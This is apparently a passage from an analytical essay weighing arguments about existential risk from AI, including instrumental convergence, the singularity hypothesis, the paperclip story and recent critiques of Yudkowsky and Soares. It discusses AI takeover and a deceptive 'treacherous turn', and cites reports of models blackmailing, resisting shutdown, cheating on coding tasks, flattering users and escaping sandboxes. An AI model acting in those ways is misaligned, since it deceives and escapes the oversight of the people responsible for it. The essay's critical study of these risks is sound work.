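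They also took the paper to LessWrong, an online forum where many proponents write. In the discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one reader imagined a human in the Go program's position, living in a simulation full of unconscious characters while everyone they love sits in a secret prison and will be tortured forever unless white wins a game of Go. The reader argued that this person would bribe the character playing black and refuse to let anyone switch them off. If a character told them it was more honourable to win by superior play, they would understand perfectly and ignore it. Another reader, who believes in objective moral truths, argued, much as Bostrom does, that a machine could know what is right and not care.

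The reader who imagined the prison also objected to the wording of the first premise. Most proponents say that a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it would. The authors acknowledged that they had meant "definitely", and that the argument changes if escape doesn't have to be certain. They also stressed that they were not denying the risk. They had tried and failed to construct a sound argument.

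Their charge of invalidity fails, because both premises can use the same sense of intelligence, an instrumental kind broad enough to plan against people. But the charge does expose an implicit premise, that an AI would have a stable final goal by which to judge any proposal to change it. Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular here. He also argues that moral reflection could save us only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Even then, morality might not favour us. Bostrom once considered that the right thing to do might be to turn matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be people. And if an AI's goals can drift for other reasons, its makers can't rely on those goals even if they set them correctly at first.

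*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses proponents of a different unjustified step, from the claim that a machine could in theory have terrible goals to a stronger claim that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues for existential risk from orthogonality alone.

### Whether most goals lead to power

Instrumental convergence is supposed to make the danger likely and not just possible. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that power, technology and resources would be useful to a superintelligence if it had them, and that it would be rational for the superintelligence to pursue them. Only the second claim predicts what a machine would do. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Grace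 makes the same point about romance, which would probably go better for her if she ruled the universe and ruling it had no drawbacks.

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose goals nobody knows. He randomly assigns each possible outcome, *W*, a score *D*(*W*) for how well it would satisfy her. Every score has the same expected value and is as likely to be a given amount above it as below it, and the scores are independent of one another. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which for an act *A* is the sum of *P<sub>A</sub>*(*W*) × *D*(*W*) over all outcomes, where *P<sub>A</sub>*(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she chooses *A*.

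When Sia chooses between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more, she is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome, while each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes of its own. Averaging two random scores tends to cancel out the extremes, so a coin toss is less likely to be the best or the worst. If the scores are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for the certain act and √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, for each coin toss. Sia then picks the certain act about 37% of the time instead of 33%.

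Gallow finds that Sia has two other biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that leave her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. The bias towards later choices resembles Turner's example, in which an agent avoids shutdown because nine of its ten possible outcomes require it to keep running. This bias makes Sia more likely to seek power, because more plans begin that way, but those plans also leave more to chance, which her first bias makes her less likely to choose. In a forum discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

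This result undermines the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, at least if that claim rests only on reasoning about rational agents. It offers little reassurance about the risk itself. If Sia could only disempower humanity or leave it alone, random goals would lead her to disempower us half the time. Gallow also proves that with four options she has at least a one in eight chance of choosing any given one. Nobody would build a machine with those odds, though the figures mean little because they depend on how one counts the options.

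Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but suspects that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Proponents can also appeal to the influence of training, because companies will train AI for long and ambitious projects, and resources help with most of those. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance about an AI's goals, and they consider the strength of instrumental convergence an open question. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an AI could want power but not enough to destroy us, much as a state can seek power and still care a little about people in other states.

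*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar verdict through formal analysis. It concludes that the claim that agents tend to seek power has some truth but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case that most worries proponents.

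Other philosophers question parts of the thesis that Gallow leaves intact. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support his conclusion. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. One objection to that paper is that people may well build AI systems that want to preserve their goals, since humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't.

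### How single-minded, and how wrong

Grace doubts that real AI systems would, like Sia, always choose the act that best serves their goal. She describes a range that starts with an ordinary thermostat. A cleverer one might also open the windows. The range ends with a system that pays for research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Useful systems might be much less goal-directed than that. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It never looks for new ways to make the house tidy, so it would never come up with disabling its owner.

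If extreme maximisers tend to cause disasters, or even minor embarrassments, customers have a reason not to buy them. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

An inconsistent system might also fail to make itself consistent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so a trader could still exploit it.

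A reader replied under Grace's post that an AI that aims to accumulate money will earn more than one that behaves like a human investor, so competition will favour the first. Grace wrote in August 2022, when it was easier to imagine that most customers would want systems that turn text into pictures or more text. Companies now also sell agents that pursue tasks with little supervision. The agents that recently escaped from their sandboxes were nowhere near building a mining empire, but their escapes suggest that a system can find unwelcome new routes to a goal without being a perfect maximiser. Nobody knows how far along Grace's range a system has to be before it could threaten humanity.

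Grace also doubts that a slightly wrong goal would be catastrophic. People's values differ, so "human values" covers a range. If an AI's goals fell within that range, its control of the future would be no worse, on average, than control by some other person. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, and that a future designed without regard to boredom might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares such an omission to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do, and an AI that learned our values from enough examples might be just as accurate.

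Her comparison works better for knowledge than for motivation because, as with Pinker's dam, a system could know what people value without making any of it a goal. Grace acknowledges a version of this problem, in which training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it is free to act on its own. Its goals could then be almost anything. Her objection is therefore strongest if developers can rule out that kind of pretence.

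Some goals are also too short-term to be dangerous. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to raise money for lessons. Grace points out that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI with very distant goals. But a fast enough system could still do great damage in a few years.

### From intelligence to power

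Even a determined AI with terrible goals would have to defeat humanity to achieve them. Proponents often say that humans dominate other animals because we are more intelligent. Grace thinks they are crediting individuals with the achievements of whole societies. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, using knowledge and institutions that other people built up over centuries. By the same reasoning, an AI slightly cleverer than any person might contribute about as much to technology as one brilliant person does. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

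Society also decides who may use what it has built. People may reasonably distrust AI systems and refuse to let them own property, vote or keep what they earn. Intelligence also seems to bring only a modest advantage, at least among humans. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

She gives much of the best reply herself. AI systems can read a large share of what humanity has written, and they would probably coordinate better than we do, so they might benefit from society's knowledge even more than people can. The outcome then depends on how much thinking they do in total. Systems that are together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably can. Developers can run as many copies of a finished system as their computers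 allow, so the total could rise quickly even if no single system were much cleverer than a person.

### Explosive growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the most dramatic claim about AI improvement, that self-improving systems will get better at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond human intelligence. The main argument of Bostrom's book depends on this claim. The table uses figures from Thorstad's paper to show how strong the claim is.

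| Pattern of growth | Time for intelligence to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | almost 350 years |
| Doubling every two years | about 20 years |
| Bostrom's model | 17.9 months |

Bostrom treats the rate of improvement in machine intelligence as design effort divided by difficulty. Suppose machines supply the effort, so that it grows in proportion to their intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty stays the same, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is exponential growth. If the difficulty also falls in inverse proportion to *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>2</sup>, and *I* becomes infinite in a finite time, which is 18 months in Bostrom's model. Real quantities don't become infinite, and Thorstad recalls a 1960 forecast in which the same kind of growth made the world's population infinite by 2026.

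He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. A single slow step can also hold up everything else. If a job takes ten hours and a machine eliminates nine of them, the job still takes an hour. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and transistors are already approaching the size of atoms. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings and weather forecasts.

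The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a linear rise in a player's rating is an exponential rise in the odds in their favour. On the usual scale, every extra 400 points multiplies those odds by about ten. Weather forecasting is a better example, because small uncertainties limit how far ahead even the cleverest forecaster can predict.

Thorstad also finds the positive case thin. David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can have huge effects, giving the example of Alan Turing, who helped design the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing can't show that progress will continue at that pace after researchers have made the easy discoveries. According to a forum summary of his paper, he thinks the past fifty years suggest that improvement has been getting harder, while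 Bostrom assumes that it will get rapidly easier.

If Thorstad is right, people would probably have much longer than Bostrom's 18 months to respond to the first self-improving systems. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not severely slow progress a little beyond current knowledge. A proponent can reply that a few doublings past the human level might be enough, without a thousandfold increase. Thorstad's objection is also much weaker against Carlsmith's argument, and against the second route in Grace's outline, in which AI systems gain influence gradually.

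### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a broader case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They dispute the step from capability to power. A system's capability is what it can do, and its power is how much it can change in the world, which depends largely on what people let it control. They expect that step to take decades, because organisations have to change their rules and habits before they can make much use of an invention. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they reorganised their factories around them.

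Slow adoption would give people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones, and that one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage. They also want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, instead of relying on control of the AI models. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so filters that protect the recipient may be a better defence than a more cautious model.

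Proponents can accept that hospitals and banks will be slow to adopt AI and still worry about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. They also think a power-seeking system might behave well in minor jobs to get important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve, but developers have to detect it first. Resilience helps against fraud, cyberattacks and most accidents, but it can't undo a permanent loss of control. The two sides still disagree about whether a dangerous system would fail in small, visible ways before it could fail disastrously.

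### The argument applied to corporations

Grace tests the whole argument by putting "corporation" in place of "AI system". It then runs roughly as follows:

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. Their goals will probably be terrible for people, because nobody can specify everything that people value, and a company that cared only about revenue would eventually harm society.
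3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Corporations cause serious problems, but hardly anyone expects them to exterminate humanity. The argument therefore proves too much if it applies at least as well to corporations as to AI.

The natural reply is that corporations differ from AI systems. Grace mentions three possible differences and says that the original argument needs to include any it depends on. The most convincing is that corporations, unlike AI systems, consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and they would die with everyone else if their employer destroyed the world. This difference would shrink if companies replaced most of their staff with AI.

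Corporations may also not be clever enough. An aircraft manufacturer can do things that no individual can, but people still make its decisions at human speed, and it faces governments and rival companies made up of equally clever people. This helps Yudkowsky and Soares, who are writing about superintelligence. It helps Grace's outline much less, because the outline covers systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large company arguably meets that standard already.

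A third possibility is that corporations are not consistent enough. Departments compete for money, and managers protect their own careers. But a proponent who relies on this has to show that AI systems will be more consistent than companies. Grace meant her examples of thermostats and tidying robots to cast doubt on that.

The differences can therefore rescue the argument, but only with two premises that its short versions leave out. One is that AI systems could act without human cooperation, and the other is that they would be much more capable or much more single-minded than existing organisations. Each of these properties is plausible for some future systems, but none follows from the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. Grace herself concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone could think it "overwhelmingly likely".

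## Short versions, changing versions and the dispute over testing

Grace could look for weak steps because she had written out every step. Most people instead encounter the argument as a thought experiment, a headline or a single number, and proponents produced many of these short versions themselves. A critic who attacks one of them may be answering something a proponent said and still not address the longer argument.

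### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration is a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips. Bostrom (2003) used it in two ways in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first used it as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, to show that a machine need not share human motives. Later in the paper he imagined an accident in which well-meaning programmers made a big mistake and their machine converted first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He warned readers that the paper could offer only a "cartoonish sketch" of its ideas.

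He continued to say that the paperclips stood for goals more generally. In a post for Oxford University Press (2014), he wrote that most possible final goals would have similar implications. In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he called the story "a cartoon example" and said that almost any other goal would do just as well.

Journalists made the paper clip example sound more like a prophecy. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opened by writing that our demise may come from a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips", and added, "So says Nick Bostrom." She then explained that he had invented the example to show how people project human traits onto machines, but anyone who stopped after the opening would have taken it for his forecast. Vice's *Simulated Universe Thinker Nick Bostrom Hasn’t Stopped Believing* said Bostrom seemed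 resigned to the inevitability of "his paper clip dystopia", and mentioned arrays of human batteries powering the robots, a detail that isn't in Bostrom's paper.

The forecast is easy to refute, since no sane company would build an all-powerful machine to make paperclips. Applied to what Bostrom meant, the objection becomes that no company would give a very powerful machine any goal that it would pursue without limit. That is LeCun's point about safeguards, and it is still a serious one. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore at least attacks a whole class of scenarios, in which an AI that its makers programmed to be friendly does something dreadful, and calls them logically incoherent. But he also describes them as predictions of "almost unavoidable" disaster, which is a stronger claim than any in Bostrom's 2003 paper.

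Proponents also disagree about what the example shows. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the forum's wiki, many readers thought the lesson was that people might give an AI the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the AI one goal and it ends up with another that looks arbitrary to them. Grace separates these two difficulties as choosing a goal and instilling it. An older version of the entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits the example to Bostrom, while the newer one credits an email by Yudkowsky. In a March 2003 mailing list message, Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips but didn't explain how it got that goal.

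In *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a commenter asks why Yudkowsky let almost everyone misread the metaphor for a decade. The question is reasonable, because critics who attacked the story about a wrong instruction during that time were responding to a version that Bostrom had published and most proponents seem to have accepted.

### A sentence, a number and a title

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen or how to prevent it. People could therefore sign it whether they feared a power-seeking superintelligence or a terrorist with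 an AI-designed virus. It also mentions only extinction, so it doesn't cover a future in which people survive but are powerless.

The statement's vagueness allowed people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign it. The vagueness also makes it a poor target for criticism. Critics are right that it offers no supporting argument, but they are mistaken if they think this reveals a fault in anyone's reasoning. Proponents make a similar mistake when they cite the signatures as though everyone had endorsed the same argument.

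P(doom), a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, is more precise than the statement but leaves out just as much of the reasoning. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that presenting moral and political arguments as mathematics is "a mere pretense of theoretical rigor". That is a good objection to a number given alone, but it's less effective when the person explains how they reached the number, because readers can then dispute each part.

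A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog did show his calculations in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at their institute, quotes the review at length in his reply. The blogger names five points at which things might go well and gives each a probability, assuming things did not go well at any earlier point.

| How things might go well | Probability | Chance of disaster still remaining |
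|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The final figure, 2.6%, covers only misaligned AI. He also gives an 8% chance to people misusing AI, so if the two don't overlap, his P(doom) could equally be given as nearly 11%. The 2.6% has no end date, and it is low partly because he expects people to react in time. Without the fourth row, it would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 6.5%. If a government decided not to prepare for a shutdown because the figure was only 2.6%, it would be relying on a number that assumes such preparation. Harms detests P(doom) for this sort of reason. He thinks it's a mistake to say "We might stop, therefore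 my P(doom) is low", because whether to stop is what people are trying to decide.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits a condition that Yudkowsky and Soares state in the book and Harms shortens to "with modern methods". Without it, the title implies that nobody could ever build a safe superintelligence. Harms doesn't believe that. He says his institute's greatest hope is that a global ban would give safety researchers time to catch up, and the extra time would be pointless if no method could work.

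Harms also separates the claim in the book's title from two others the book makes: that people might plausibly build superintelligence with something like today's methods, and that the world should take dramatic action to stop until it has better methods. Someone who expected better methods to arrive first could accept the title's claim without worrying much about it.

He adds that the book does not tell readers to be more than 90% sure, and that a non-expert who is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book has made a mistake. This is sensible advice, but the title does not encourage readers to follow it. When someone says flatly that everyone will die, people assume that he is very sure, and Harms confirms that Yudkowsky and Soares are very pessimistic. A reviewer can fairly ask whether the book justifies that much confidence.

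### How deep learning changed the argument

In 2003 Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal. He reasoned that a machine with a friendly goal would want to keep it, just as a true friend wants to go on caring about you. Because he feared that nanotechnology might arrive first, he also concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Few proponents would now recommend either. Developers train today's language models through deep learning instead of writing a goal into them.

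Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, argued that the published case had not caught up. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, was speaking to effective altruists, many of whom were considering a career in AI safety. He retold the paperclip story with a factory owner who finds a finished superintelligence on his doorstep, with a slot for inserting a goal. His criticisms were these:

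- The story needs one system to leap far ahead of every other, and it isn't clear why anyone should expect that.
- In machine learning, the feedback that shapes a system's behaviour comes first and the ability develops gradually, which is roughly the reverse of the story.
- Proponents say that human preferences are too subtle to write down. But nobody can write down how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, and machines have learned to do both.

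The second criticism fits his own version of the story better than it fits Bostrom's. In the interview with Ford, which came out at about the same time, Bostrom's paperclip AI starts out dumb and gets better at running the factory until it is clever enough to take control. The third criticism is more damaging because, like Grace's comparison with drawing faces, it means proponents must argue that a machine won't adopt the values it has learned about.

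In a podcast two years later, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel questioned the step from "most possible goals would be disastrous" to "an AI will probably have a disastrous goal". Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open (with ten windows, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations do), but engineers still close them all. He argued that the process that produces a technology matters more than a count of the possible designs. A proponent therefore needs a claim about training, which Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution is supposed to provide.

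In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written at Bostrom's institute, Tom Adamczewski traced how the case was changing. He found that *Superintelligence* combined a focus on misalignment, the assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and the conclusion that catastrophe was likely. Bostrom's argument relied on this jump at several steps. The jump would let one system get far enough ahead to dominate the world, prevent people from solving the problem by trial and error, and make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. If AI improved gradually, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and get caught.

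Later arguments dropped one or more of the three. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept misalignment but not the jump, and argued that human values might gradually fade from importance as AI systems took over the economy. Adamczewski thought they were undecided about whether to call that an existential risk. Others also dropped misalignment and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that these later arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones, and that the harms in the last group were rarely existential.

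In a summary in the comments, one commenter raised the obvious objection to the gradual version, that people would fix misaligned systems while they were still weak. The commenter answered that an early fault might be visible but hard to fix, and that the system might be useful enough that people would keep using it anyway. Garfinkel said in 2020 that much of the newer case still rested on a few recent blog posts. Carlsmith's long report, whose argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, filled much of that gap the following year.

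### Revising and retreating

A proponent who changes his argument may be learning something or avoiding a challenge. Garfinkel used the term "justification drift" for when a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons for being interested change, and he compared it to a car's check-engine light. If proponents offer a new reason each time the last one is refuted, someone independent should review their case, although their conclusion may still be right.

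One way to tell a revision from a retreat is to check whether the person also changes the conclusions that depended on the old premise. Christiano and Grace gave up the sudden jump and described a different, slower disaster. That was a revision, and it had a drawback, since the new disaster was harder to call existential. Someone who gives up the jump when a critic objects, then tells another audience a week later that a single AI could seize the world overnight, has only retreated.

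Some of the drift may come from changes in who belongs to the community rather than from anyone changing their mind. A commenter on Adamczewski's post said that some people surely feared misuse most in 2010, and that the community may have since come to include them. The commenter added that some of the early worries had nothing to do with sudden growth, and that some of the new ones, such as an arms race, assume that countries expect sudden growth. A critic who says "they used to fear a sudden takeover and now they fear misuse" may be talking about two different groups of people.

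According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares's core argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, yet they still say that engineers will get only one try. Adamczewski had traced that claim to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so they need another reason for it. They point to a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Safety methods tested before the gap must work the first time after it. This doesn't strictly require a jump, because even a gradual rise has a first moment at which an AI could win. But the slower the rise, the weaker the argument, because the last systems before the gap are more like the first ones after it and developers can learn more from them.

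### A review and a reply

Bentham's Bulldog wrote an unusually sympathetic critical review. He rejected the book's near-certainty but called his own estimate of 2.6% "totally fucking insane" and encouraged readers to take jobs in alignment. He also complained that the book often used parables instead of arguments. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares relied on the comparison with evolution and mostly ignored how evolution differs from training. Harms replied that the book gives simple arguments first and then discusses intuitions at length, which helps newcomers most. He conceded that the main text doesn't cover all the differences between evolution and training.

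Harms objected mainly to the five stages. He first complained that people can shrink any probability by adding steps, an objection Carlsmith had anticipated. Harms then gave an example in which the same method makes doom look likely. Suppose someone says that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and gives 99% for each year because it sounds modest. Since 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37, the chance that everyone dies is 63%. The blogger had defended himself in advance, saying that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all, and that each of his figures assumed the earlier safeguards had failed.

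Harms doubts that the blogger had really imagined those failures. By the fourth row of the table, both ordinary training and the specialists' methods have failed. The problem is then harder than the blogger expected, and the companies may be more careless, so 60% for a timely shutdown could be too high. But two visible failures might also alarm people into acting, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which effect is bigger.

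They also disagreed about present AI systems. The blogger gave 70% to ordinary training partly because existing models are "nice and friendly". By ordinary training he meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more common. Harms replied that several chatbots had been far from nice, and that such feedback teaches a model to please the people giving it. If slaveholders had trained one, he wrote, it would have learned to argue for slavery. When they talked, the blogger said it was more that the models "weren't agentic", meaning that they didn't act independently, than that they were nice. Harms added a note that he might have read "human feedback" too literally, and that much of that section of his reply might fail if the blogger had meant current safety methods in general.

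### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are much less friendly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. They complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to", so they respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one.

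No text speaks for all proponents, but several set out the reasoning clearly enough to be criticised. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, the first of which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. Carlsmith's six-premise argument was also available. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, a commenter who thought the case for AI existential risk was stronger than Yudkowsky and Soares's book made it seem wished that the essay had combined several texts into the strongest version of the argument. Another replied that this could mean inventing a view that Yudkowsky and Soares would reject, and that readers can reasonably expect a new book to present its authors' best case. The same commenter reported that the philosopher Will MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier had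 both complained that the book's argument had changed too little since the rise of deep learning. The book was therefore a fair target for Barnett and colleagues, but refuting it would not refute Carlsmith's argument.

They mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any observation. Under the theory, a model that misbehaves is showing its alien drives, and one that behaves well was only trained to seem nice. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

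One commenter answered that it's silly to demand empirical evidence about a future system when the danger follows logically from what the system would be. Barnett and colleagues had already said that it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing hostile superintelligence. They ask only for a theory with testable predictions about earlier systems. Engineers can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load that nobody has put on it, and people believe the calculation because the engineers have tested the steel. The commenter's better point was that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That could be true, but anyone who proposes such a theory should also predict roughly when the behaviour will start.

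The cookie example also leaves out how much people already know about colleagues, who are human and mostly haven't been trained for months to seem generous. A language model is more like a job applicant who has rehearsed with the interviewer's marking scheme, so the interviewer can't learn very much from his pleasant answers. But millions of people also use these models in situations that no one rehearsed, and good behaviour there is stronger evidence.

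Barnett and colleagues also attack the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could change people only through their genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think it is more like raising a child, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. A commenter objected that gradient descent follows a rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, and that developers choose what to reward largely by feel, so being able to change every number doesn't mean they know what to change it to.

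In Harms's slaveholder example, as in the lending example, training works. Harms worries there that people will teach a machine the wrong values, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it won't learn the values people teach. Evidence that training works would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's worry, but it could strengthen the one in Harms's example.

Barnett and colleagues dispute the claim that there is only one try by pointing to companies such as Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at a similar intermediate stage, which would let people find and fix faults, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons, which would roast you once grown however long that took, but Barnett and colleagues fairly reply that nobody has data on dragons.

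*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* makes a similar complaint, while maintaining that AI is dangerous. It objects that many arguments for extinction risk contain so many unstated assumptions that they are "not even unfalsifiable", and that this can reduce attention to the real dangers.

### Alien or human

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as signs of alien drives: blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, models choosing to let a human die to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, flattery by ChatGPT, and conversations that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare.

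Their reply counters the claim that AI would be "alien", but it does little to show that AI would be safe. A commenter pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster. Barnett and colleagues had already answered that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and so can't consistently object to AI that is morally similar to people. That argument works against Yudkowsky and Soares, but not against someone who fears both more intelligent people and human-like AI. One can also doubt that AI must be human-like to be safe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes up that question in criticising the book.

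The theory of "human drives" is also hard to test, because models learn from so much human writing that nearly anything they do will resemble something a person has done. When Yudkowsky and Soares mention the strange behaviour that odd, deliberately misleading inputs can produce, Barnett and colleagues set it aside because future AI systems may not face such inputs. Their essay doesn't describe any behaviour that would count as alien, though by their own standard it should.

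Cheating also doesn't support one theory in particular. A commenter argued that Yudkowsky's institute deserves no special credit for predicting such failures, since others had already seen them, and cited two experiments. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight piece. These failures support the general premise that a system can earn its reward without doing what its makers wanted, but they don't show that a more capable system would have a lasting goal of its own.

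### Which observations would count

Neither side has listed the observations that would change its mind premise by premise. The following table is one way to do it.

| Premise | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| People can build superhuman AI | Systems finish longer and longer projects without help | Progress stalls for years despite more money and computing power |
| It will pursue goals over long periods | Agents find new ways round obstacles to finish a task | Systems that don't plan ahead do the same jobs just as well |
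| It will have goals that nobody intended | Unwanted aims survive training against them and appear in new situations | Developers correctly predict how new models behave in unfamiliar situations |
| It will seek power or resist correction | Agents avoid shutdown or acquire access because this helps with an unrelated task | Agents with real opportunities to do so accept correction, even when they think nobody is watching |
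| It could defeat human defences | Agents repeatedly get through well-run security | Defenders with AI improve as fast as attackers |
| People won't fix the problem in time | The same faults return in more capable models, or become harder to detect | Faults become rarer and milder as models become more capable |

The table omits the orthogonality thesis because the thesis is about what is possible, so no number of well-behaved machines could refute it. Barnett and colleagues differ most from Yudkowsky and Soares on the later premises, and evidence for one premise may have no bearing on another. For example, if a model resists shutdown in a test, that supports the fourth premise but not the fifth.

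Deception makes this harder. Harms says that tests already reveal plenty of misbehaviour, but that even if they didn't, he would not believe that language models were aligned. That's reasonable if he means he would still have serious doubts, but it breaks a rule of probability if he means a clean result would make no difference. Whenever one result of a test should make someone more confident of a claim, the opposite result should make them less confident.

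Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is misaligned. She expects a test to find misbehaviour 90% of the time if the model is misaligned and 50% of the time if it isn't, because safe models have faults too. If the test finds misbehaviour, her estimate should rise to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.20), or 73%. The second row assumes that a misaligned model can often hide its misbehaviour, so the test catches it only 60% of the time.

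| | Test finds misbehaviour | Test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model can rarely hide | 73% | 23% |
| Model can often hide | 64% | 55% |

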